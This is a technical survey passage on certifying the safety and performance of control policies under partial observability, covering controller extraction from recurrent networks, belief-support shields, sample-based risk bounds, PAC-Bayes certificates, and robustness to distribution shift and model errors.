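The solution is $v_0\approx7.13$, and the corresponding equations for wind give −0.01, which is therefore the controller's worst-case value. A few equations are enough even though a run can include any number of tests, because the controller always returns to one of the same nodes.

A recurrent network might store the lead as a single number $h$, which it changes to $0.9h+1$ after "calm" and $0.9h-1$ after "windy". This sensibly gives recent reports more weight. But $h$ can take up to $2^t$ values after $t$ reports, and each value needs its own equation. For a short run, one could still list every history and add up the results, but in a maze problem with 22 possible observations, ten steps already allow up to 27 trillion histories.

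No general method can check whether a recurrent policy stays safe forever. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) proves that this problem is undecidable, because recurrent networks can simulate a general-purpose computer. The problem is decidable for a fixed number of steps, and the paper's tools can also settle some cases of unlimited length. The tools check every path the environment allows, so they show whether a failure is possible but not how likely it is.

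### How LEXPOP trains and checks a controller

Hudák and colleagues combine a network's ability to learn in large problems with a controller's exact value. Their method, LEXPOP, repeats five steps:

1. Train a recurrent network with PPO on simulated runs from a small buffer of environments, which usually starts with six chosen at random.
2. Run the network and record about a million steps of observations and actions.
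3. Build a finite-state controller that imitates the recorded behaviour.
4. Find the environment in which this controller has its lowest value, and compute that value.
5. Add that environment to the buffer and continue training the same network, until time runs out.

Hudák and colleagues tried two ways to build the controller. Alergia, an existing algorithm, arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches after which the network behaves in a statistically similar way. Their own method trains a second network to predict the first one's actions, but limits its memory to a fixed number of nodes. They can then read off the probabilities of the actions and of the next node for each node and observation. They also trained such a restricted network directly by reinforcement learning, but it explored poorly and learned much more slowly.

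Step 4 uses the same calculation as the route example, with random choices added. Let $z$ be the observation in state $s$, $\delta(a\mid n,z)$ the probability that the controller picks action $a$ at node $n$, and $\eta(n'\mid n,z)$ the probability that it moves to node $n'$. The Markov chain over pairs of a state and a node then has the transition probabilities

$$P\big((s',n')\mid(s,n)\big)=\eta(n'\mid n,z)\sum_a \delta(a\mid n,z)\,T(s,a,s').$$

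The largest single POMDP in the experiments has about 520,000 states, so a three-node controller gives a chain of at most 1.6 million pairs. When there are many environments, PAYNT searches for the worst one, as it does in the robust gradient method.

The certificate is valid even if training goes badly. LEXPOP trains with artificial rewards, such as 40 for reaching the target, and a discount factor of 0.995 per step. Step 4 computes the controller's value under the original objective, without the artificial rewards or discounting. A mistake in the first three steps can produce a bad controller, but the value computed for that controller will still be correct.

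The search in step 4 also compensates for the network's forgetting. About 60% of the 256 parallel simulators run the newest environment in the buffer, and each older environment gets 40% as many as the next newer one. This formula allots less than one simulator to an environment added six rounds earlier, so the network may lose its skill there, but the search for the worst environment still covers it.

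### What extraction costs

In the first set of experiments, each problem was a single POMDP. Hudák and colleagues compared LEXPOP with SAYNT, the solver that did well on some of the earlier averages, and gave each about half an hour. The first four rows of the table show expected rewards and the last three show success probabilities, and higher is better for both. The LEXPOP figures come from the extraction method with a fixed number of nodes and are averages over the middle half of ten runs.

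| Problem | States | SAYNT | LEXPOP's network (simulated) | LEXPOP's controller (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| Network, small | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −7.70 |
| Network, large | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

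The extracted controllers had only three nodes and lost little value. They clearly beat SAYNT on the five larger problems, roughly matched it on Maze, and did much worse on Rocks. The network's values are estimates, and the simulations counted any unfinished run as a failure, so small differences between the last two columns may not be real.

The second set of experiments had many environments per problem, a one-hour limit, and the robust gradient method as the comparison. These are worst-case values:

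| Problem | States | Environments | Robust gradient method | LEXPOP's controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 294.68 |
| Obstacles(8,5) | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −218.29 |
| Network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.78 |
| Avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −163.15 |
| Drone | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Avoid, large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −170.53 |
| Moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.79 | −86.86 |

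The gradient method did better on the two smallest problems, where it can complete many exact updates. It did very poorly on Drone and Moving obstacles because each update takes the whole state space into account, and the experimenters had to limit its controllers to a single node before it could finish even one update. Those two rows therefore show that LEXPOP scales better, but they are weak evidence of which method would find the better controller given enough time.

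Extraction was also harder with many environments, because the network's memory must track both the state and the environment. On the large Avoid problem, the gap between the network and the controller grew as the network improved. Hudák and colleagues simulated the network only in the environments in its buffer but judged the controller by its worst environment in the whole set, which explains part of any such gap. To isolate the effect of memory, they retrained the imitating network without the ten-node limit. It then matched the original network on the same environments, so the limit caused the loss there.

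### The certificate belongs to the controller

The computed value of 0.59 for Drone means that the extracted controller succeeds with at least that probability in all 3,200 environments. This bound does not apply to the network, which may do better or worse and may have a different worst environment.

To extend the certificate, one would have to bound how often the two behave differently. Imagine running both in environment $i$ with the same random numbers. The two runs are identical until the first time the policies choose different actions. If that happens in at most a fraction $\varepsilon_i$ of runs, and the total reward of a run is always between $L$ and $U$, then

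$$\big|V_i(\text{network})-V_i(\text{controller})\big|\;\le\;\varepsilon_i\,(U-L).$$

For a success probability, $U-L=1$. If the network and the Drone controller disagreed at least once in at most 5% of runs in every environment, the network would succeed with probability at least 0.54. Close imitation at each step isn't enough to ensure this. If the two disagree 1% of the time at each step, they can disagree at least once in 63% of 100-step runs, which makes the bound useless. The limit on disagreement must also hold in every environment on the list, but LEXPOP records the network's behaviour only for those in the buffer.

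Simulation can give a more direct, statistical guarantee for the network, without needing a controller. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 16,000 independent runs in each of the 3,200 Drone environments, or about 51 million runs in total, would be enough to estimate all the success probabilities with 99% confidence that none is overestimated by more than 0.02. This would take a lot of computation and would have to be repeated after any further training.

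Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also check the network itself. They fix a situation, such as a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, and ask what share of the network's possible memory states would lead it to a bad action. Computing this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. Their method, RNN-ProVe, therefore trains a classifier to recognise memory states that the policy can reach, samples from those, and estimates the share that leads to a bad action, with a stated margin of error and confidence level.

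That share equals a probability of failure only if the agent's memory is equally likely to be anywhere in the region. It covers a single decision rather than a whole run, and it is not a worst-case value. The classifier learns from training histories which memory states are reachable, so it could wrongly reject states that arise in a new environment.

Marzari and Marchesini object that methods for extracting controllers scale exponentially with the size of the network's memory. The objection is fair for earlier methods that round each number in the memory to a few levels. A memory of 32 numbers with three levels each has about $2\times10^{15}$ combinations. LEXPOP avoids this by fixing the controller's number of nodes in advance, but the controller may then achieve a lower value than the network.

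Often the simplest solution is to deploy the extracted controller instead of the network. This is reasonable if the controller's computed value is good enough for the task, the real sensors produce the same finite set of observations as the model, and the deployed controller makes its random choices with the probabilities that the verifier used. It is a poor choice if extraction loses too much performance, as on the large Avoid problem, or if the robot relies on a camera. With a camera, another network has to turn images into the model's observations, and the model must include that network's errors as part of the environment.

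A controller also has no entry for an observation missing from the model. A network would still produce some action, but nobody has checked whether that action is good.

### Shields

A *shield* checks each action a policy proposes and blocks any that could lead to an unsafe state. Because the shield works with any policy, its guarantee covers the network that is actually running. The guarantee covers only safety, so the network can still perform badly at its task.

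Under partial observability, the shield has to work without knowing the state. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, solve this by tracking the set $B$ of states that are still possible, called the *belief support*. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new set is

$$B'=\{\,s' : T(s,a,s')>0 \text{ for some } s\in B,\ \text{and } O(s',a,o)>0\,\}.$$

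A shield tracks the set of states the agent could be in, which amounts to the belief update without the probabilities. Before deployment, an algorithm computes a *winning region*, a collection of these sets from which some policy can avoid all bad states forever and reach the goal with probability 1. The shield allows an action only if every observation that could follow it leads to another set in the region. According to *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023), the shield only needs to store the region and make this check as the agent runs.

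A POMDP with $n$ states can have up to $2^n-1$ belief supports, or about 137 billion for 37 states. Junges and colleagues avoid listing them all by using a solver for logical constraints, which builds up a large winning region piece by piece. The region never includes an unsafe belief support, but it may leave out some safe ones, so the shield may be stricter than necessary.

### Wrong numbers and impossible events

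Like other guarantees that hold with probability 1, a shield's guarantee depends on which transitions and observations are possible, not on how likely they are. So if the hidden state includes a label for the environment, the same shield works in every environment on the list, whatever the prior probabilities of the environments, as long as each is positive.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) states how accurate the model must be. If the aim is only to avoid bad states, the model must contain every transition that can happen, and it may contain extra ones. If the agent must also be able to reach a goal, the model must contain every transition that can happen and no others. With extra transitions, the shield might let a robot wait at a door that opens in the model but never in reality.

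Suppose a shield for the route example must prevent the robot from taking the short route in wind. Since no report rules out wind, the shield always blocks the short route. This is the right decision whether the test is 85% or 60% accurate and whether the probability of wind is 0.1 or 0.4, but the shield still blocks the route after a hundred "calm" reports in a row.

Now suppose the modeller believes the test never misses wind. A "calm" report then removes wind from the set of possible states, and the shield allows the short route. If the real test occasionally misses wind, the shield can let the robot into it after a single false "calm", and nothing in the robot's records would look wrong at that moment. A mistake in the model is easier to notice when an observation is impossible in every remaining state, because the set becomes empty and a designer can program the robot to stop when that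 happens.

### Testing the shield

Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid problems with 37 to 5,976 states. Computing each shield took 2 to 167 seconds. They trained agents with REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, and counted the episodes in which an agent broke the safety rule. The table gives averages over the six problems, across 5,000 episodes.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
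|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem because the simulator and the shield used the same model. They show that the software works, but they couldn't reveal an error in the model. The last row is more surprising. After 1,000 episodes, the experimenters applied the shield less and less often, and the agent learned to avoid most of the unsafe actions by itself. Its remaining violations show that a network trained with a shield loses the guarantee when the shield is removed.

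The shields often helped the agents learn too. On the Obstacle problem, a random policy crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. On Evade, however, a random policy with a shield reached the goal only 8% of the time.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, show that a shield that ignores probabilities can fail. In TaxiNet, an aircraft follows the centre line of a runway using a camera and a neural network that sometimes misjudges its position. A shield based on belief supports had no winning region on this problem, so it blocked almost every run from the first step. On their version of Obstacle, which has 50 states but only three observations, 98–99% of runs got stuck because the shield blocked every action. On a version of Refuel with 344 states, there were too many belief supports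 to compute the shield. The shield worked well on CartPole, where a single observation almost identifies the state.

Their alternative estimates a range for each observation probability from labelled data and tracks all the belief states that these ranges allow. It permits an action only if it is safe with probability at least $\beta$ under every one of them. On TaxiNet, failures were fewest at $\beta=0.9$. At that setting, with observation probabilities drawn at random from the ranges, 25.5% of runs failed and 21.5% got stuck. The method is therefore more useful than a shield that blocks everything, but it is still far from safe.

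The guarantee is also weaker because the small risk at each step adds up. In these problems, it ensures safety over $H$ steps only with probability $\beta^H$, which is 0.12 over TaxiNet's 20 steps. It holds only if the ranges contain the true probabilities and the model of the aircraft's movement is exact. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) warns that some popular shields that evaluate each action separately guarantee no overall level of safety, even when the agent sees the whole state.

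All these shields assume that someone can supply a model of what can happen. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments*, Delgrange (2026) considers this assumption least realistic in open-ended settings, where guarantees matter most. Delgrange's example is a delivery robot that trains in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts that never appeared in training drive there. A shield built from that model would let the robot take the shortcut.

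## Bounding failure in new environments from a sample of environments

Shields and worst-case policies both require someone to specify what can happen. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) consider making the environment part of a POMDP's hidden state. They call this appealing but infeasible, because someone would have to specify a distribution over every environment the robot might meet. It is often easier to collect example environments, by flying a drone on many different days or handing a robot arm many different objects. If these examples and future environments are drawn independently from the same distribution, the examples can be used to bound how often a policy will fail in a new environment.

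### The lowest value in a sample

Suppose an engineer has a finished policy, draws 300 environments and can compute the policy's exact value in each. Let $v$ be the lowest of the 300 values. Now rank all possible environments by the policy's value and consider the worst fraction $r$ of them. If the violation risk of $v$ is greater than $r$, then all 300 draws missed that worst fraction, which happens with probability at most $(1-r)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives

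$$(1-r)^{300}=0.01,\qquad r=1-0.01^{1/300}\approx0.015.$$

With 99% confidence, the next environment therefore has at most a 1.5% chance of giving the policy less than $v$. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the environments, the kind of policy or the shape of the distribution. It also shows how many environments the engineer needs for a smaller risk:

| Risk bound, with 99% confidence | Environments needed |
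|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 |

At one new environment a day, establishing a risk bound of 1 in 10,000 would take 126 years. Confidence is much easier to increase, since going from 99% to 99.9999% only triples the number of environments needed. A better formula would not make a low risk much easier to establish, because a policy that fails in one environment in 10,000 has a 97% chance of passing in all of 300 sampled environments, so the sample usually contains no failures.

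The draws must also be independent. If the weather comes in spells of about ten days, 300 days in a row give roughly as much information as 30 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1.5% to about 14%.

### Estimating each environment

An engineer seldom knows the exact value of a policy in a real environment. Schnitzer and colleagues assume only that one can run the system in each sampled environment and record what happens. Their method has five steps:

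1. Divide the sampled environments into a training set and a verification set.
2. Train a policy on the training set alone.
3. In each verification environment, count how often each action led to each next state, and turn these frequencies into intervals for the transition probabilities.
4. Compute the policy's lowest value over all the MDPs that fit the intervals.
5. Take the lowest result over the verification set as the certified value $v$.

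The split matters because a policy tends to do better in environments that shaped it than in new ones.

The intervals in step 3 have to be wide. All the intervals for one environment must be correct together with probability at least $1-\gamma$, and the experiments use $\gamma=0.0001$. The method divides $\gamma$ among the unknown transitions. If each of the drone model's 86,912 transitions needed its own interval, an outcome that followed an action 300 times in 1,000 would get an interval of about 0.22 to 0.39, compared with 0.27 to 0.33 for an ordinary 95% interval. Pooling the counts of transitions known to have the same probability narrows the intervals.

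The theorem that turns these results into a guarantee comes from scenario optimisation, the study of how well a solution that satisfies a sample of constraints will satisfy the next one. For $N$ verification environments, it gives a risk bound $\varepsilon$ that holds with confidence $1-\eta$. To find $\varepsilon$, one may choose any $K\le N$ that allows a solution and solve

$$\Pr\{X\ge K\}-(1-\eta)=\Pr\{Y\le N-K\},$$

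where $X$ and $Y$ each count the successes in $N$ independent trials. A trial succeeds with probability $1-\gamma$ for $X$ and with probability $\varepsilon$ for $Y$.

The equation combines two sources of uncertainty. The first is the error in estimating each environment, which enters through $\Pr\{X\ge K\}$, the probability that at least $K$ of the $N$ lower bounds are valid. The second is having only $N$ environments, which enters through $\Pr\{Y\le N-K\}$, the probability that at most $N-K$ of them fall in a region of total probability $\varepsilon$. Up to $N-K$ lower bounds may be wrong, and nobody knows which, so the theorem treats that many environments as possible failures. If the engineer knows every environment exactly, then $\gamma=0$ and $K=N$, and the equation reduces to $\eta=(1-\varepsilon)^N$, as in the simple case.

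With 300 environments, the guaranteed probability that all the lower bounds are valid is only 0.97, less than the required 0.99, so $K$ has to be below 300. Schnitzer and colleagues report a risk bound of 2.7%, close to the 2.8% that the equation gives if two lower bounds may be wrong. If only one may be wrong, it gives about 2.2%. Recording more runs in each environment narrows the intervals and so raises the certified value, but it doesn't change $\varepsilon$.

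### Results on the benchmarks

Because the environments were simulated, the experimenters could compare each certified value with the policy's true lowest value in the verification set. They also drew 1,000 new environments to estimate the true violation risk.

| Benchmark | True lowest value | Certified value | Risk bound | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone (success probability) | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
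| Aircraft collision avoidance (success probability) | 0.595 | 0.590 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle (success probability) | 0.785 | 0.777 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Betting game (expected coins) | 30.78 | 30.65 | 0.027 | 0.005 |

In two further benchmarks, where lower values are better, the certified values were within about 1% of the true ones.

The estimated risks are as expected. If 301 environments come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the last has about a 1 in 301 chance of falling below the other 300. The risk bound is much higher because it must also hold for unlucky samples.

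The certified values are so close to the true ones partly because the experimenters recorded up to a million runs in each environment. For the drone, each new environment is a new day outdoors. A patient team could fly it on 300 different days, but could not complete a million flights on each day.

A user can also leave out the worst few environments in the sample, which raises both the certified value and the risk bound. For the drone, leaving out the worst five gives a risk bound of 5.2%, and leaving out the worst ten gives 7.5%. The user should choose how many to leave out before seeing the results, because choosing afterwards would require a further correction.

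A certificate can be valid for a very bad policy. One reinforcement-learning method produced a policy for the semi-autonomous vehicle, and the policy's certified success probability was 0.0002. Even for the good drone policy, the certificate guarantees only that the next flight in a new environment will succeed with probability at least $0.973\times0.71\approx0.69$.

### Certifying a network from its runs

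*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) omits the intervals for transitions and computes a lower bound on the policy's value in each sampled environment directly from the outcomes of many runs. If the policy succeeds in 990 of 1,000 runs, for example, its success probability in that environment is at least 0.97 with 99.99% confidence. The user sets a required value, counts the environments whose lower bounds fall below it, and obtains a risk bound from an equation similar to the earlier one.

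The method needs no model of the states, so it also works for simulated robots with continuous movements. It certifies the network itself, whereas LEXPOP's certificate covers only the extracted controller. On a grid problem that both this method and the interval method can handle, it gave tighter guarantees from the same data, and its advantage was larger on a bigger grid.

With few environments, however, the risk bound can't be very low. Because the user can choose $K$ after seeing the data, the method divides the allowed 1% chance of error by $N+1$, which raises the bound. With 200 environments and the settings from the experiments, the equation gives a risk bound of about 7% even if the policy meets the requirement in all of them. If the values were known exactly, the bound would be 2.3%.

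Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) also distinguish a policy's average performance in a new environment from the outcome of its next run. A warehouse robot may slip occasionally and still do enough work, but a single failure may be unacceptable in a medical decision. To certify the next run with standard methods, one should use only a single run from each sampled environment, because even a thousand runs on the same windy day give little information about how often windy days occur.

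### PAC-Bayes certificates

PAC-Bayes theory provides certificates without a separate verification set. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that a result is close to the truth with high probability.) The designer chooses a prior distribution $P_0$ over policies before looking at the sampled environments, then uses those environments to choose a new distribution $P$. In a new environment, the robot draws its policy at random from $P$.

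Suppose that each run has a cost between 0 and 1. Let $C_S(P)$ be the average cost in the $N$ sampled environments and $C_{\mathcal D}(P)$ the expected cost in a new one. Majumdar and colleagues use the bound

$$C_{\mathcal D}(P)\le C_S(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}},$$

which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The KL term, which measures how far $P$ has moved from $P_0$, is a charge for fitting the sample. If $P_0$ is uniform over 50 policies and $P$ puts all its probability on one, the KL term is $\ln50\approx3.9$. With $\delta=0.01$, the square root is then 0.24 for 100 environments and 0.026 for 10,000.

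A badly chosen prior $P_0$ loosens the PAC-Bayes bound but leaves it valid, whereas a POMDP prior that puts the wrong weights on calm weather and wind makes the policy's computed value wrong.

In one experiment, a simulated ground vehicle with a depth sensor had to cross a field of 20 to 40 cylinders without a collision. It had 50 candidate steering rules. The guarantees below use a tighter form of the bound and hold with 99% confidence.

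| Training environments | Guaranteed success rate | Estimated true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

A grasping neural network trained on 2,000 objects had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% and grasped 82% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the KL penalty grasped about 78% and had no guarantee.

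These guarantees limit how badly a policy does on average, over both the random draw of the policy and the new environment. If a company drew one network and installed it in every robot it sold, the guarantee would not cover that network by itself. Unless each run is scored only 0 or 1, the same average could also come from slightly bad results in many environments or very bad results in a few.

Later work has tried to improve on this approach. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) uses generative models to build a better prior when real environments are scarce. *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (2021) combines sampling with a worst-case guarantee, so its certificate covers new environments from the sampled distribution and any disturbance from a given set. This makes sense if a team can collect examples of obstacle layouts but can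 only bound the strength of wind gusts.

### When deployment environments come from another distribution

All these certificates assume that the next environment comes from the same distribution as the sample. The experiments on violation risk can't test this assumption, because their new environments also came from that distribution.

Suppose the sample comes from a distribution $\mathbb P$ and the deployment environments from $\mathbb P'$. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one event:

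$$d=\sup_A\,\big|\mathbb P'(A)-\mathbb P(A)\big|.$$

"The policy's value is below $v$" is one such event. Its probability under $\mathbb P'$ is therefore at most $d$ higher than under $\mathbb P$, so

$$r'(\pi,v)\le r(\pi,v)+d.$$

If $d=0.1$, a risk bound of 2.7% becomes 12.7%. The bound of 0.01% that took 46,000 environments becomes 10.01%.

In the route example, suppose the probability of wind rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so that $d=0.2$. The short route's risk of earning less than 10 also rises by 0.2, but the long route still earns 4. The distance measures only the change in the weather, so the bound has to allow for the policy whose risk rises most.

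It is hard to establish that $d$ is small. If we record 300 wind speeds in summer and 30 in winter, with instruments precise enough that no two readings are equal, then treating each sample as the whole distribution puts the two seasons at the maximum distance of 1. Sorting the readings into bands gives a more reasonable estimate, but it misses differences within a band and in unrecorded conditions such as ice. Data can therefore give a lower bound on $d$, but an upper bound needs further assumptions.

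Testing the policy in the new conditions is often more practical. If its value is at least $v$ in 34 independent winter environments, the simple calculation limits the winter violation risk to 12.7% with 99% confidence. This matches the bound for $d=0.1$ but requires no assumption about $d$. However, somebody has to run the policy in winter, presumably under supervision, before the guarantee exists.

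*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) considers the case where data come from a simulator, deployment is in the real world, and both distributions are unknown. One then has to supply some information about how the two distributions differ, and the paper uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If every wind speed rises by 0.1 metres per second, this distance is 0.1. As *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) points out, the Wasserstein distance can stay finite when the new distribution includes cases that the old one ruled out. The KL divergence is then infinite.

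A small Wasserstein distance can still have a large effect on the violation risk, because many environments may lie just above the certified value. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) uses a general inequality to bound this effect. If a score's probability density never exceeds $L$, shifting the score's distribution by a Wasserstein distance $W$ changes the probability of falling below any threshold by at most $\sqrt{2LW}$. Suppose the score is a drone's success probability and is spread evenly over a range of width 0.2, so that $L=5$. An average change of 0.001 in the score could then add $\sqrt{2\times5\times0.001}=0.1$ to the violation risk.

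### Building a shift into the certificate

Majumdar and colleagues extend their bound to every deployment distribution within a chosen KL divergence of the training distribution. They tested it with cylinders whose average radius was 0.11 m larger than in training. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 93.0% without a shift and 80.3% with one. The robust policy's actual success rate in the new environments was about 91.8%. They could set the limit on KL divergence at 0.0819 because they had defined both distributions and could calculate the divergence between them. By the same inequality, a shift of that size could raise a violation risk of 2.7% to about 11%.

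Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, object that the allowance for a shift in this earlier work is a constant that does not depend on the policy. That is true of the training formula, but the final certificate also depends on the policy's cost. Their bound adds $\rho L(K)$ to the average cost of a controller $K$, where $\rho$ is the largest Wasserstein distance the user wants to allow for and $L(K)$ is the most that the controller's cost can change per unit of change in the disturbance. In the route example, the long route would need no allowance, because its reward is the same in any weather.

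The experiment used a small simulated linear system with a radius of $\rho=0.08$. A typical training disturbance had a length of about 0.09, so the radius allowed for a change almost as large as the disturbance itself. When the disturbances shifted, the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was too low for every sample size, while the robust bound held. The robust controller also had a lower cost. But the shift was chosen to stay within the radius, so the experiment doesn't show how to choose $\rho$ for a real machine.

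*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) also uses a Wasserstein ball of a given radius, but to bound the probability that a system leaves a computed region. Each of these methods takes the size of the shift as an input, so its certificate is only as credible as the reason for choosing that size.

Engineers must therefore choose between simulated and real environments for their sample. Each simulation of the ground vehicle took about 0.01 seconds, so running one policy in 46,000 simulated environments would take less than eight minutes. But the certificate would then apply only to the distribution that the designer wrote, as in domain randomisation. Real environments may come from the right distribution, but there are rarely thousands of them.

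Majumdar and colleagues tested one certificate on hardware. They chose policies for a small drone using 1,000 simulated environments, which gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and then flew the drone among real obstacles in a netted area. A motion-tracking system calculated what a depth sensor would have measured, so the test didn't include real sensor errors. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. This agrees with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it, since a drone with a true success rate of 75% would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

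## Errors in the prior, the transition probabilities and the sensor model

A modeller can list the right environments, states and observations and still get the probabilities wrong. The weather records may cover an unusually calm year, or the sensor may have worn since its last calibration. The policy's actual value then differs from its computed value, and the policy may or may not still be the best one.

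### Wrong numbers in the route example

The policy that tests the weather and takes the short route only after a "calm" report earns 8.1 on average in calm weather and −3.6 in wind, a difference of 11.7. If the true probability of wind is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the policy's average value falls by $0.2\times11.7=2.34$, from 6.93 to 4.59. Testing is still the best policy, because 0.3 is below the threshold of 0.35.

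If the test is correct with probability $q$ in either kind of weather, the policy earns $3+6q$ in calm weather and $-41+44q$ in wind. With a true accuracy of 0.70 instead of 0.85, it earns 7.2 and −10.2, and the average with the original prior is 5.46.

| True probability of wind | True test accuracy | Test policy | Best policy without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 6.93 | 5 (short route) |
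| 0.3 | 0.85 | 4.59 | 4 (long route) |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 5.46 | 5 (short route) |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 1.98 | 4 (long route) |

With either error alone, testing is still the best choice, but with both, testing is much worse than the long route. The separate drops add up to 3.81, but the combined drop is 4.95, because a poor test is most harmful in wind and wind is now more common.

A worst-case guarantee doesn't use the prior, but it depends on the sensor model. The test policy's worst-case value falls from −3.6 to −10.2 when the sensor's accuracy drops to 0.70.

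### What a wrong prior can cost

For any policy whose value $V_i$ in each environment is known, the effect of a wrong prior is easy to bound. If $d$ is the total variation distance between the assumed weights $\hat w_i$ and the true weights $w_i$, then

$$\Big|\sum_i \hat w_i V_i-\sum_i w_i V_i\Big|\;\le\; d\,\big(\max_i V_i-\min_i V_i\big).$$

A policy that performs similarly in all environments is therefore insensitive to the prior.

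Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, bound something different: how much an agent loses by using the best policy for the wrong prior instead of the best policy for the true one. If each step costs between 0 and $C$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{4\,d\,C}{1-\gamma}.$$

(The paper defines total variation as $2d$, so its formula has a 2 in place of the 4.) In the proof, switching from one prior to the other changes the value of the agent's policy by at most half this amount and the best achievable value by at most the other half.

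The bound is very loose in the route example. A trip earns between −41 and 10, so its total cost relative to the best outcome is between 0 and 51. The same argument, without discounting, bounds the loss at $4\times0.2\times51=40.8$, but the actual loss at $p=0.3$ is zero. The theorem is useful mainly because it covers every POMDP with bounded costs and shows that the loss approaches zero as the assumed prior approaches the true one.

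However, total variation is a strict measure of closeness. It compares the probabilities of events, so it treats a wind strength of exactly 0.499 as entirely different from one of exactly 0.5. *Weak convergence* is less strict and only requires the probability to end up close to the right place. But Kara and Yüksel show that weak convergence isn't always enough. In one of their examples, an agent estimates a number and is penalized by the square of its error. The true number is 0.5 or 1, with equal probability, and a coarse gauge shows only whether it is at least 0.5. The gauge always reads "high", so the best estimate is 0.75, with an average penalty of 1/16.

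Suppose the agent's prior has 0.499 in place of 0.5. In its model the gauge distinguishes 0.499 from 1 perfectly, so the agent estimates 1 whenever the gauge reads "high". Its average loss is then 1/8, twice the minimum. Using 0.4999 instead would not reduce the loss.

The problem comes from the sharp threshold. If the probabilities of the sensor's readings change smoothly with the true state, as they do when a gauge adds Gaussian noise to the true value, then weak convergence is enough under mild conditions on the costs and the motion. This matters for priors estimated from data, because the recorded frequencies of exact wind speeds generally converge to the true prior only weakly, however many days the engineer records. They converge in total variation if the engineer instead records each day as one of a few categories, such as calm or windy.

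### Errors that recur at every step

A wrong prior is a single mistake at the start of a run. A wrong transition probability or sensor error rate can affect every step. The earlier method of comparing runs that share random numbers shows the difference. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the two distributions of the next state and observation. A fixed controller's runs in the model and in the real environment then separate with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and a run has $H$ steps, the controller's true and computed values differ by at most

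$$\varepsilon\,\big(0+1+\dots+(H-1)\big)=\frac{\varepsilon H(H-1)}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 0.45 out of a possible 10 for a ten-step run and 49.5 out of a possible 100 for a hundred-step run. The error can grow with the square of the horizon because an early difference can affect all later rewards.

Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, prove results for wrong transition models that match those for wrong priors. Under mild assumptions, the loss from using a wrong model disappears as the model converges to the true one in total variation. Weaker forms of convergence are enough if the motion and the sensor meet further restrictions. They also show how demanding total variation is for physical systems. If a model has a robot moving exactly 1 metre and it really moves 1.001 metres, the total variation distance is at its maximum.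 Random variation in the motion removes this problem. If the distance travelled is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a shift of a millimetre gives a total variation distance of only about 0.004.

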